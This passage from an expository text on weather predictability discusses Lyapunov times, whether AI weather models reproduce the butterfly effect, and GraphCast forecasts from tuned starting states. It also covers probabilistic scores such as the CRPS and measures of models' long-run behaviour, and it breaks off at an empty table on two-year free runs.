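Forecasting centres produce twin experiments as a by-product of their daily work. In 1982 Lorenz pointed out that yesterday's two-day forecast and today's one-day forecast are for the same moment and come from the same model, so the difference between them shows how errors would grow if the model were perfect. The difference between a forecast and the later analysis (the centre's best estimate of the actual state, which combines observations with a short forecast) also includes the effect of errors in the model.

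Bednář and colleagues applied both comparisons to ECMWF forecasts from 1986 to 2011, using the height of the 500-hectopascal level over the Northern Hemisphere. The model has too many variables for the rescaling method, so they fitted several growth laws to the curves. They then corrected the results by fitting the same laws to a toy atmosphere whose exponent they could calculate. They estimate that the ECMWF model's exponent is between 0.32 and 0.41 per day, which gives a Lyapunov time of 2.4 to 3.1 days and a doubling time of 1.7 to 2.2 days. The correction is not entirely independent, because they chose the toy atmosphere's settings so that its exponent would be close to the ECMWF model's.

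Meteorologists usually count a forecast as useful while its anomaly correlation, the correlation between forecast and outcome after subtracting climatology from both, stays above 0.6. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best forecasts meet that test for around ten days, up from seven three decades earlier. This practical horizon is 3.2 to 4.1 of these Lyapunov times.

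For a realistic forecast, a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error of 0.89 standard deviations, or 63% of the saturation level. If the error took ten days to reach that level under Lorenz's growth law, it must have started between 3% and 7% of saturation. This agrees well with the starting errors of about 2% to 9% that Bednář and colleagues needed to match the ECMWF curves, although the calculation ignores the model's own errors.

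### Today's data and near-perfect data

Zhang and colleagues distinguish practical predictability, which is what forecasters can achieve with realistic errors in the data and the model, from intrinsic predictability, which is what they could achieve if both were nearly perfect. They estimated the difference with the ECMWF model on a 9-kilometre grid. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set of forecasts, the starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty in current analyses, and in the other set they differed by a tenth as much.

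Cutting the initial error tenfold extended the forecasts by up to five days. The horizon formula, which assumes constant exponential error growth, gives a slightly larger gain of 5.6 to 7.2 days with the exponent of Bednář and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues conclude that predictability probably has a limit, which may be about two weeks for midlatitude weather.

One of their cases shows how little forecast skill remains at that range. In January 2016 a cold surge brought temperatures more than 5 °C below normal to most of northern Europe. The 15-day forecast missed it. A second forecast, whose starting state differed from the first's by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted extreme cold over the United States instead.

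The physical explanation for the limit is that tiny errors grow in three stages. They first grow very fast in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, where they scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Gravity waves and the air flowing out of the storm tops then spread them into the surrounding atmosphere. Finally, they grow with the large weather systems, doubling about once a day, until they reach the size of the planet. Today's forecasts skip the early stages because their starting errors are already large enough to grow directly in the large systems. The early stages would start to dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their current size, so forecasts are not yet near the limit.

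### An AI model given tiny errors

Twin experiments that simulate the storms themselves take a great deal of computing. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, used 1.3 million processor-core hours for five three-day forecasts with ICON, a German physics-based model, on a 2.5-kilometre grid. The same experiment with Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather, took 16 core hours. If AI models amplified errors as the atmosphere does, researchers could study predictability with very little computing.

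Selz and Craig started both models on 26 June 2021, when strong storms were developing over North America. They ran each model from starting states that differed by as much as the current uncertainty in those states, and then by a thousandth as much. They measured the gap between runs by difference kinetic energy, the variance of the wind between runs about nine kilometres up.

ICON and Pangu-Weather broadly agreed when the initial errors were of realistic size. When the errors were a thousand times smaller, ICON showed the expected burst of early growth, but Pangu-Weather did not. The differences between Pangu-Weather's forecasts grew at nearly the same rate as with the larger errors, and a map of them looked much the same. After three days, the energy of these differences was five orders of magnitude lower than in ICON. Because this energy is proportional to the square of the wind differences,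 the wind differences were about 300 times too small.

This experiment also shows how much the atmosphere's Lyapunov time depends on what is measured. With realistic starting errors, ICON's difference energy grew at 1.7 per day, so the wind differences grew at 0.85 per day, giving a Lyapunov time of 1.2 days. That is less than half the Lyapunov time for the height of the 500-hectopascal level. Wind differences emphasise smaller weather systems than height differences do, and the experiment covered a single date, which may not be typical. A ten-day forecast would span 8.5 Lyapunov times by the wind estimate and 3.2 to 4.1 by the height estimate, so days are a better unit for weather forecasts.

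### Newer models

Selz and Craig (2026) expanded their test to six AI models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They kept Pangu-Weather and added GraphCast; FourCastNet; Aurora, which is much larger than Pangu-Weather; GenCast, which generates random samples of future weather; and NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional fluid solver with learned formulas for clouds and storms. They also varied the initial error from the full current uncertainty down to a thousandth of it and ran each model for 45 days. They counted a forecast as failed once its difference energy passed a quarter of the saturation level.

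| Model | Early growth of tiny errors | Horizon as the initial error shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| ICON (physics-based) | Fast, in areas of rain | Levels off at 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | None | Keeps rising |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | None | Keeps rising |
| FourCastNet and GenCast on graphics processors | Weak, from numerical noise | Bends only at the smallest errors |
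| NeuralGCM on graphics processors | Fast, from numerical noise | Levels off at about 17 days |
| GraphCast on ordinary processors | Fast, from numerical noise | Levels off at about 17 days |
| GraphCast on graphics processors | Fast, from numerical noise | Levels off at about 15 days |

The results in the lower rows look more realistic than they are, because graphics processors normally run these models with reduced numerical precision, and the resulting rounding errors are larger than the tiny differences being tested. The extra error growth was scattered over the globe instead of following the rain, and at small scales it stopped at least ten times below the level at which a physical error would saturate. It disappeared when FourCastNet and NeuralGCM ran on ordinary processors, so a horizon measured on graphics processors can reflect the computer's arithmetic as much as the atmosphere.

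Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four models that create their own ensembles by injecting random noise, among them GenCast and a version of NeuralGCM. In all four, the spread moved from small weather systems to larger ones over five days, as it should. They conclude that such models have difficulty reproducing the fast initial growth at small scales. The evidence comes mostly from NeuralGCM, whose spread at 400 kilometres started more than ten times too low and never caught up. The other three started near saturation at that scale, so their spread could not grow quickly there. The study also used a single starting date, the same one as Selz and Craig.

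Some AI models remove differences between starting states. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) tested several models by adding random noise of one standard deviation to their starting states. Aurora and SFNO, the design used in FourCastNet, removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but drifted towards unrealistic states, and GraphCast amplified the noise early on.

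### Why twin runs of a damping model overstate predictability

Removing noise can be useful, because real starting states contain measurement errors. But a twin experiment compares the futures of two slightly different, equally possible atmospheres. If a thunderstorm forms over Kansas an hour later in one than in the other, the two would grow increasingly different in reality, but a damping model predicts nearly the same weather for both.

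If a model's first step shrinks a difference to a tenth and the difference then grows at the correct rate, the twin forecasts take 2.3 Lyapunov times longer to separate. That is 5.6 to 7.2 days at the rate estimated by Bednář and colleagues. For Pangu-Weather, the delay comes from missing growth. Its wind differences are 300 times too small and need another 6.8 days to catch up at ICON's later growth rate of 0.85 per day. Someone who relied on the twin forecasts would conclude that near-perfect data could extend forecasts by about an extra week. This overestimate grows as the initial error shrinks, because ICON's early growth speeds up while Pangu-Weather's does not.

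With starting errors of today's size, AI and physics-based models amplify differences at similar rates, and Selz and Craig found no sign that the missing burst harms ordinary forecasts. But they say it might matter on particular days, such as during violent storms over North America, which sometimes spoil forecasts for regions downstream.

### Why the fast growth is missing

Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data. The errors in the analyses used for training are about a thousand times larger than the smallest differences between starting states in the test, so two such states are compatible with almost the same set of true atmospheric states. Training on squared error pushes a model towards the average of the possible futures, which is almost the same for both starting states. By this account, even a perfectly trained deterministic model should fail the test.

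Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give a different cause, which they call coarse-graining. Training data leave out small motions, short time intervals and some variables, and a model trained without the fast motions cannot learn how they amplify errors. They tested this on Lorenz's 1996 toy model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks with the same design and squared-error objective, changing only which variables the data included and the time between data points.

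Networks given only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but showed no early burst of error growth, and their Lyapunov exponent for those variables was about an eighth of the true value. Networks given all the variables at the solver's own time step reproduced the true exponent and the burst, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The toy data contained no analysis errors, and all the networks were trained to minimise squared error, including those that reproduced the burst. So neither analysis errors nor the averaging that squared error encourages can explain the missing burst in this system.

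The same data allowed the networks to predict the past. A network trained on past weather in reverse time order stayed above a correlation of 0.6 for 6.5 days into the past, even though running a dissipative system such as the atmosphere backwards should be practically impossible, because friction turns into explosive growth. Forecasts of the future stayed above that level for 9.1 days. The fully informed networks for the toy system did fail quickly when run backwards, as the system's equations do.

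Pangu-Weather allows a test on real weather because its developers trained four separate networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each on its own. The 24-hour network stayed skillful for 9.3 days and showed no burst of error growth. The 1-hour network's errors grew fast, at a rate that depended on their size, but it stayed skillful for only 2.0 days.

This evidence is weaker than that from the toy system. A forecast with hourly steps makes 24 times as many one-step errors as one with daily steps. If the errors per step were equal, the extra steps alone would shorten the horizon by ln 24, or 3.2, Lyapunov times, which is 4 to 10 days depending on the growth rate. The shorter horizon might therefore come from accumulated model error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in the 1-hour network, whose spread at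 the smallest scales grew beyond what is physically possible.

The two explanations are compatible, because data on past weather are both inaccurate and coarse, and either fault would hide tiny differences. If coarse data do produce models that track large weather systems without reproducing the fast growth of small errors at finer scales, the lack of a butterfly effect partly explains these models' skill. It also makes them poorly suited to measuring how far ahead weather can be predicted.

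### Starting states tuned to the outcome

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, approached the limit from the other direction. Instead of asking how fast nearby forecasts diverge, they asked whether any starting state exists from which GraphCast follows the real weather for longer than two weeks. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can calculate how the error of a whole forecast would respond to a small change in every number of its starting state. Their method repeats these steps:

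1. Start from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and run a two-day forecast.
2. Compare every six-hour step with what ERA5 shows for that time and add up the squared errors.
3. Trace the error back through the network and adjust the starting state slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. After up to a hundred rounds, lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved start.

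They did this for every midnight and noon (Greenwich time) in 2020, 732 starts in all, tuning each over 14 days. At ten days, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts from the original ERA5 states, equivalent to a 63% cut in root-mean-square error. The reduction in squared error ranged from 77% to 91%. The advantage shrank after day 14 and disappeared near day 30.

The researchers repeated the tuning for 61 of the dates, using double-precision arithmetic and a 32-day window. The anomaly correlation for the 500-hectopascal height stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and was significantly higher than that of the untuned forecasts until day 33. Smoothing does not explain this result, because the forecasts of most variables varied about as much as the real weather, though the humidity forecasts were too smooth. Twelve more cases, using a different reconstruction of past weather,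 gave similar results.

The changes to the starting states were about as large as typical analysis errors. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. However, adding the average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each date.

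The tuned initial conditions helped another model much less. When Vonich and Hakim used them in Pangu-Weather, the average error reduction peaked at 21% on day 4, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only one of the two tuned time levels and lacked some of GraphCast's variables, which explains part of the shortfall. Part of the tuning must also have compensated for GraphCast's errors.

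### What kind of limit this is

Vonich and Hakim define predictability as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the forecast error. Earlier researchers defined it as the time by which two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones. In the Lorenz system with exact arithmetic, the new definition gives no limit, because a perfect model started from the exact state never fails. The earlier definition still gives a finite limit for any finite initial error. Vonich and Hakim's method measures how long a forecast can follow the truth given the faults of the model, the arithmetic and the search for a starting state.

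They reply that GraphCast's grid is too coarse to contain thunderstorms. If errors from such small motions made large weather systems unpredictable within two weeks, the missing storms should ruin every GraphCast forecast in that time, whatever its initial conditions. Because some initial conditions produce forecasts that stay skillful for a month, they infer that small motions may affect large ones only weakly.

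Shadowing weakens this inference. As in the tent map, a tiny shift in the starting value can have the same effect as a later disturbance, so someone who knows the later disturbances can choose a start that allows for them. The tuning procedure uses the later weather and can adjust 10.8 million numbers. The weather it has to match contains 64 times as many, but far fewer of them are independent, because neighbouring values in a weather map are closely related. A forecast from a start that compensates for storms on day 5 would stay close to the truth even if those storms strongly disturb the large-scale flow. The atmosphere is more complicated than the tent map, and nobody knows how long such compensation can last, but shadowing the weather for a month does not by itself rule out a two-week limit.

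Numerical precision matters for the same reason. In a twin test, Vonich and Hakim found that differences between GraphCast runs shrink at first and then double about once a day. A difference that doubles daily grows a billionfold in 30 days, so the initial state has to be right to about nine digits in the directions of fastest growth. Single precision offers about seven, which fits their finding that tuning windows beyond 14 days added little skill in single precision and that double precision extended it. The tuned initial states are also far more precise than any observing system could deliver, since analysis errors are millions of times larger than one part in a billion.

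Another worry is that tuning resembles an adversarial attack, in which tiny, meaningless changes to an image make a neural network misclassify it. Vonich and Hakim answer that they minimise the forecast error instead of maximising it, that ten times as many rounds of tuning bring no appreciable further gain, and that the average changes make physical sense. These are fair arguments that the tuning isn't purely adversarial, but they don't show how much of each date's adjustment corrects errors in the starting weather data and how much compensates for errors in GraphCast.

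### Separating the starting state from the model

Vonich and Hakim took up that question in November. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the starting states fixed and tuned the network for each forecast by training a small correction to its weights, using 36 starting dates in 2017. The correction had about 90,000 parameters, roughly 0.25% of GraphCast's size, and cut the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as tuning the starting state had. Tuning both together did hardly better than tuning either one.

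So the source of the improvement cannot be determined from its size. Errors in the data and in the model degrade forecasts in similar ways, and correcting one can also compensate for the other. Weather centres have long known this problem from estimating starting states.

To separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast itself, the researchers tested each change to the starting state on a second model, Pangu-Weather. They kept the change only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's, they changed GraphCast's weights instead.

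| Average cut in height error over days 1–10 | Starts tuned for GraphCast alone | Starts that Pangu-Weather also had to approve |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, tuned starts only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, same starts | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, tuned starts and weights | – | 75% |

The gap between the models fell from 64 to 10 percentage points, so much of the apparent improvement in the starting state was specific to GraphCast. The 21% error reduction that transferred better estimates how much improved starts would help a forecaster who uses another model. At the growth rate of Bednář and colleagues, cutting the error by 21% extends a forecast by 0.24 Lyapunov times, or 14 to 18 hours. Some of that 21% may still come from correcting faults common to both models, since both learned from ERA5.

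In the last experiment, Vonich and Hakim gave GraphCast a separate weight correction for each day of the forecast. This cut the ten-day loss by 87%, compared with 79% from tuning the initial conditions, but they consider overfitting to the particular sequence of weather more plausible here. They write that this makes them less certain of their earlier view that month-long skill is evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

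### What the evidence says about two weeks

The best evidence for a limit comes from physics-based models, in which the horizon stops lengthening as the initial error shrinks. But the model that resolves storms took too much computing to run for more than three days, so the plateau at 12 to 13 days comes from coarser versions. The plateau also depends on how much error is tolerated, and in other twin experiments errors level off at 17 days in midlatitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. Nobody can check these figures directly, because the real atmosphere can't be rerun from slightly different initial conditions.

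Twin runs of AI models provide little evidence for or against the two-week limit. In some, the horizon keeps rising because the models lack fast error growth, while in others it levels off because of rounding noise. The experiments with tuned starts show that GraphCast can follow a month of real weather if its starting point is chosen using knowledge of that month's weather. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, a review by Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), limits its claim to predictability beyond two weeks "within AI models".

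Daily weather forecasts now reach about ten days, and a reasonable estimate is that they could reach about fifteen with much better data. A claim of useful day-by-day skill at four weeks needs evidence from forecasts whose starting states were set without using the later weather. Vonich and Hakim suggest trying their tuned starting states in a physics-based model. If those states kept a storm-resolving model accurate beyond two weeks, that would be much stronger evidence against a fixed limit than GraphCast's own forecasts are.

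## Judging forecasts beyond the horizon

Beyond its horizon, a single forecast run no longer predicts the system's state at a given moment. Evaluators can still test whether the forecast probabilities match how often events happen over many cases, and whether a model that runs freely for a long time behaves like the system on average.

### Ensembles and a score for probabilities

An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, each consistent with the measurements. The forecast is sharp while the members stay close together. As they separate, their spread shows how uncertain the forecast has become. Past the horizon, the members of a good ensemble are spread over the whole attractor, and the forecast is the same as climatology.

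The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares an ensemble with what happened. If X and X′ are members picked at random and x is the outcome, then

CRPS = average of |X − x| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of an ensemble is its members' average absolute error minus an allowance for their spread, which is half the average difference between two members picked at random. Both picks may be the same member. Lower scores are better. Suppose four members forecast 1, 3, 5 and 7 °C and the temperature turns out to be 6 °C. The average error and the average difference between picks are both 2.5 degrees, so the score is 2.5 − 1.25, or 1.25 degrees. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. Forecasting only the ensemble's mean, 4 °C, would therefore score 2 degrees.

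The CRPS is a proper score, so forecasters get their best average result by stating the probabilities they believe. In a simplified Lorenz system where X is always +8 or −8, depending on which way the fluid turns, a forecaster who gives +8 a probability p scores 16(1 − p)² if X is +8 and 16p² if it is −8. Far beyond the horizon the two values are equally likely, so the average score is 8(1 − p)² + 8p², which is lowest at p = ½.

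| Forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| Even odds | 4.0 |
| 80% on one direction | 5.4 |
| Certainty about one direction | 8.0 |
| Flat line at X = 0 | 8.0 |

False confidence therefore counts against the forecaster. The flat line would have half the squared error of a confident guess, but here it only ties with it.

The same holds for a variable that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A single late run of a perfect model still scores worse than a flat line, as it did by absolute error (1.13σ against 0.80σ), but a large ensemble of perfect runs scores better than both, at 0.56σ. The score worsens to 0.61σ if the ensemble's spread is half what it should be, and to 0.66σ if it is double.

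Small ensembles need a correction. The average score of a perfect ensemble with M members is 1 + 1/M times that of a very large ensemble from the same model, so ten members score 10% worse. Averaging |X − X′| only over pairs of different members removes this penalty.

### Skill against climatology

A CRPS of 1.25 degrees might be excellent in a place with changeable weather and poor in one with steady weather. Judges therefore compare it with the score of climatology for the same place and date:

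skill = 1 − CRPS of the forecast/CRPS of climatology

This is the skill measure of Wesselkamp and colleagues, with the CRPS in place of the absolute error. Their relative forecast horizon becomes the lead time at which skill reaches zero, so it doesn't require choosing a tolerance.

For normal distributions and an ensemble with the right spread, skill equals 1 − √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the ensemble's mean and the outcome. A correlation of 0.6 gives a skill of 0.20, and 0.3 gives only 0.05. A perfect ensemble's skill approaches zero but never reaches it, so in practice its horizon is the lead time at which a judge can no longer distinguish the skill from zero, which depends on the number of cases. It takes about 45 independent cases to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero by two standard errors, and a year contains only 26 separate two-week periods.

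The skill of an imperfect model can fall below zero. An ensemble that has lost all information about the state of the system and has half the right spread has a skill of −0.08. Widening it to the right spread raises its skill to zero without adding any information.

### Forecasts for weeks two to six

Weather forecasters call the range from two to six weeks subseasonal, and some call it the "predictability desert". In October 2026 Hannah Guan, Soukayna Mouatadid and colleagues published a method for this range in *Nature*. A machine-learning model learns the errors an existing forecasting model tends to make and corrects that model's new forecasts (Winn 2026, *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*). In *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, Mouatadid, Weyn and colleagues (2026) call the approach probabilistic bias correction and apply it to both physics-based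 and AI models.

The forecasts are for conditions averaged over time. The correction doubled the accuracy of a leading forecasting model over this range and won an international forecasting competition. Winn reports that the corrected forecasts are the first to beat climatological averages between two and six weeks, but that claim depends on the measure. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* reports that the team's earlier method raised the skill of ECMWF's subseasonal model in the contiguous United States by 60–90% for temperature and 40–69% for precipitation. Such percentage gains make sense only if the uncorrected forecasts already had some skill. Skill can also remain small after doubling. For example, an increase from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the CRPS from 95% of climatology's to 90%.

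Averaging over time makes skill possible at this range. Suppose that 10% of the variance of daily temperature, after subtracting the average for the date, comes from slow influences such as El Niño, which the forecaster can predict perfectly. The other 90% comes from weather that changes unpredictably every three and a half days. For a single day, the forecaster can predict 10% of the variance, for a skill of 0.05. A two-week average contains four independent spells of weather that partly cancel, so their contribution falls from 90% to 22.5% of the daily variance, while the slow part stays at 10%. The forecaster can then predict 31% of the average's variance, for a skill of 0.17.

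Bias can hide this skill. In the same example, the squared error of the best two-week forecast is 69% of climatology's. If the forecasts are also too warm by half a standard deviation of the two-week averages, the squared error rises to 94%. A program trained on many past forecasts can estimate the bias and subtract it, but it can't restore information lost through the growth of small errors.

The two-week limit on forecasting the weather on a particular day came from the 1966 panel, and Lorenz's own estimate was about three weeks. Even if such a limit is strict, a forecast that the second half of next month will be colder than usual can be right, because it doesn't predict when a cold front will arrive. Paul (2026), in the Popular Science article *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, nonetheless says that the work in the *Nature* paper "challenges 50 years of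 chaos theory". Judah Cohen, a co-author of the paper, credits Lorenz with a theoretical two-week limit that may have discouraged research on longer ranges.

Cohen also argues that the atmosphere keeps returning to certain patterns and that one pattern makes the next more predictable. This is compatible with chaos too. A chaotic system visits some parts of its attractor more often than others, and its slow components can stay predictable long after its fast ones have become unpredictable, as in the coupled Lorenz systems.

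Mouatadid and colleagues also present case studies of extreme winter weather in the eastern United States and Europe, which their system predicted several weeks ahead. They shared those forecasts on social media in real time, so the forecasts cannot have benefited from hindsight. But case studies chosen because an extreme event happened leave out false alarms. A forecaster who warned of severe cold every week would do well in all of them. Even the CRPS stops being proper when calculated only for the weeks that turned out to be extreme, so the average score over all weeks is better evidence.

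### Measuring long-run behaviour

Evaluators can also run a model freely for thousands of steps, discard the first part, and compare the rest with a long record of the system. The comparison does not depend on timing, so it remains valid however far the two have diverged.

The most direct comparison is between the states each one visits. Divide the state space into boxes, and let p be the share of time that the system spends in a box and q the share that the model spends there. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

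D = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum runs over all boxes, and D is zero if the shares agree everywhere. With one box per wing, D is 0.22 if the Lorenz system spends half its time on each wing and a model spends 80% on one and 20% on the other.

The measure penalizes some faults much more than others. A model that spends half its time away from the attractor, but otherwise visits it in the right proportions, has q = p/2 in every box and a D of only ln 2, or 0.69. But D is infinite if the model misses even one box that the system visits. Programs avoid infinite values by giving empty boxes a small probability, so the score of a flat-line forecast depends heavily on the probability chosen.

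Durstewitz and colleagues warn that the number of boxes also affects the result, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. They describe an alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a model's states are all shifted by 0.1 standard deviations in one variable, its distance in that variable is 0.1, regardless of the number of boxes.

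A second measure compares power spectra. A power spectrum shows how much of a variable's variance comes from oscillations at each frequency. If f and g are the spectra of system and model, each scaled to add up to 1, their Hellinger distance is

H = √(1 − Σ√(fg))

This distance between spectra runs from 0 for identical spectra to 1 for spectra with no frequency in common. Researchers usually smooth the spectra before comparing them. Too much smoothing removes real differences, and too little makes a tiny shift in a peak look like a large error.

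The fractal dimension describes how finely folded the attractor is. It can be estimated by counting the boxes of edge length s needed to cover the attractor. The count grows in proportion to s^(−D₀) as s shrinks, where D₀ is the dimension. The Kaplan–Yorke formula instead uses the Lyapunov exponents, added from the largest down for as long as the total stays above zero. The dimension is then the number of exponents added, plus their total divided by the size of the next exponent. For the Lorenz system this gives 2 + 0.906/14.572, or 2.06. A judge can also compare the forecast model's largest exponent with the system's, estimating both by the same method.

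### Series that fool the scores

If the states in a long true record of the Lorenz system are put in random order, the shuffled series visits every box in state space exactly as often as the original, so the distance between their state distributions is zero. Its mean, variance and box-counting dimension also match. But each state is now unrelated to the one before it, so a forecaster could learn nothing from the series about how the system changes over time.

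Comparing power spectra detects shuffling, because a shuffled series has about the same variance at every frequency. If all the variance of the original is spread evenly over the lowest tenth of the frequencies, the Hellinger distance between the two spectra is 0.83. Randomising the timing of each oscillation while keeping its strength preserves the spectrum. But the values then tend towards a bell curve and the two-winged attractor disappears, so comparing state distributions detects the change.

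Scores based on how often a forecast visits each state and on its power spectrum cannot distinguish the true record from the same record run backwards, because reversal changes neither. But the reversed record gets the motion wrong. In the real system, the swings around one wing of the attractor widen until the flow switches to the other wing, whereas in the reversed record they narrow. Checking a one-step forecast reveals the error, because the reversed record moves in the opposite direction.

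### How long the records must be

Durstewitz and colleagues recommend free runs of at least 1,000 to 10,000 steps. The number of Lyapunov times covered matters more than the number of steps, because neighbouring steps contain almost the same information. If states become independent every 1.5 Lyapunov times, as assumed earlier, distinguishing a model that spends 60% of its time on one wing from one that spends 50% takes about 100 independent stretches, or 150 Lyapunov times. Distinguishing 52% from 50% takes 3,750 Lyapunov times.

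Short records also give even a perfect model a D above zero. For two samples of N independent states from the same system, spread over K boxes, D averages roughly K/N when N is much larger than K. With 30 boxes along each axis, the Lorenz attractor occupies on the order of 1,000 boxes, so two samples of 10,000 independent states would give a D of about 0.1. The simplest remedy is to measure D between two separate stretches of the true record and compare the model's D with that value.

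### Good forecasts and good statistics

Durstewitz and colleagues used these measures in their 10,000-step runs of pretrained models on real data, expressing the short-range error as a multiple of the average change from one step to the next. The models were Chronos, its successor Chronos-2, Panda, the recurrent model TiRex, and their own DynaMix, a recurrent network with about 10,000 parameters that learned from simulations of 34 systems. During training, DynaMix ran freely for long stretches between resets to the true state. The researchers report that the error-doubling time, ln 2/λ, is a good interval between resets.

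| Model | State distance, soil temperature | Short-range error, soil temperature | State distance, road traffic | Short-range error, road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMix | 0.06 | 1.89 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Chronos | 8.92 | 7.24 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.27 | 1.59 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Panda | 1.15 | 1.60 | 4.47 | 0.99 |
| TiRex | 3.00 | 1.91 | 3.41 | 0.59 |

For soil temperature, DynaMix has by far the most realistic long run, but Chronos-2 and Panda forecast the next values better. For traffic, Chronos-2 beats DynaMix on both measures, probably because traffic nearly repeats from day to day, so a model that falls into a repeating cycle is close to the truth. The group that built DynaMix also produced this ranking.

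Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, reduced DynaMix to a rule with one parameter, called DynaBase. It looks up the past state c nearest to the current state z, and the state c′ that followed c, and predicts

next state = c′ + α(z − c)

If α is 0, the rule copies what happened last time and ends in a repeating cycle. If α is 1, the forecast stays the same distance from the past trajectory. If α is slightly above 1, small gaps grow, and the forecast can be chaotic.

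Across 54 chaotic systems, choosing α to minimise the error of the next step gave a median α of 0.960, so gaps shrink and the forecasts are generally not chaotic. Choosing it to minimise the distance between state distributions over 10,000 steps gave a median of 1.009. The Lyapunov exponents of the models fitted the second way had a correlation of about 0.90 with the true ones, compared with 0.18 for the first. The table gives medians over the 54 systems and includes two older methods.

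| Method | State distance | Spectral distance | Error over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBase, fitted to the state distribution | 1.76 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| DynaBase, fitted to the next step | 4.34 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Copying the successor of the nearest past state | 5.00 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Straight-line rule fitted to nearby past states | 2.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| DynaMix | 3.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The copying method always ends in a cycle, yet its spectral distance is as good as the best chaotic model's. A cycle copied from a long stretch of data contains nearly the right mix of frequencies, and smoothing blurs the remaining difference, so the Lyapunov exponent is a better test for this fault.

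Over 10 steps the two versions of DynaBase are equally accurate, but over 100 steps the one fitted to the next step has a third less error (0.71 versus 1.06). This is probably partly because, as described earlier, a forecast with shrinking gaps avoids the large errors of a realistic one. The straight-line rule is by far the most accurate method at short range. Its long-run figures leave out runs that diverged, so they make it look more accurate than it is.

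DynaBase leads in state distance partly because one version was fitted to minimise that measure, which Hemmer and colleagues then used to compare the methods. When they fitted α to the Wasserstein distance instead, the state distance was 2.16, still better than any other method in the table. The rule also stays close to recorded data, so it inherits much of the attractor's shape. Its state distance was 2.70 with 1,000 past states and 1.31 with 3,000.

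DynaBase was also tested with α fixed at 1.006, a value estimated from other systems, on a ten-variable version of Lorenz's 1996 model with fast and slow parts. Chronos-2 had the smaller error over the next ten steps, 0.69 against 1.01. But its state distance was 6.89 against DynaBase's 0.19, and its spectral distance was 0.89 against 0.12. Judging only by short forecasts would have favored the model whose long-run behavior was much less realistic.

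### Conditions the model has not seen

Good long-run statistics under familiar conditions may not carry over to new ones. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, tested this with a model of three species in a food chain. The populations fluctuate chaotically when the environment's carrying capacity, K, is below about 0.9998. Above that value they fluctuate for a while, and then the predators die out.

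Zhai and colleagues trained transformers and reservoir computers on data for K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with K as an extra input. Both forecast well for several Lyapunov times at those values. At K = 1, the reservoir computers forecast the collapse, but the transformers' forecasts kept fluctuating. The researchers then raised K in steps for 50 trained networks of each kind, with 20 runs per network. All the reservoir computer runs eventually collapsed, at a K very close to the true threshold, but only 38% of the transformer runs did, at a K of about 1.15. On a model of voltage collapse in a power grid and on the Ikeda map, the reservoir computer runs again always collapsed, and the standard transformer runs almost never did. Pretrained foundation models also did poorly when tested without further training.

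Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to design, because a reservoir computer is itself a dynamical system and a transformer is a fixed function of recent inputs. Accuracy may also have contributed, since the transformers' errors at the training values were 13 times as large for the food chain. Either way, a long run at K = 0.98 would not have exposed the fault. Judging the forecast requires a reference record from the new conditions, which for real systems such as ecosystems often exists only after the collapse.

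### Two years of free-running weather

*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* tests eight AI weather models for three faults as each runs freely for two years. A model blows up if its extreme values grow exponentially. It loses the seasons if the size of its departures from climatology relative to the real atmosphere's passes a threshold. The third fault is too much energy in features smaller than 400 kilometres. The table gives the day on which each fault appeared in near-ground temperature.

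| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasons | Excess small-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
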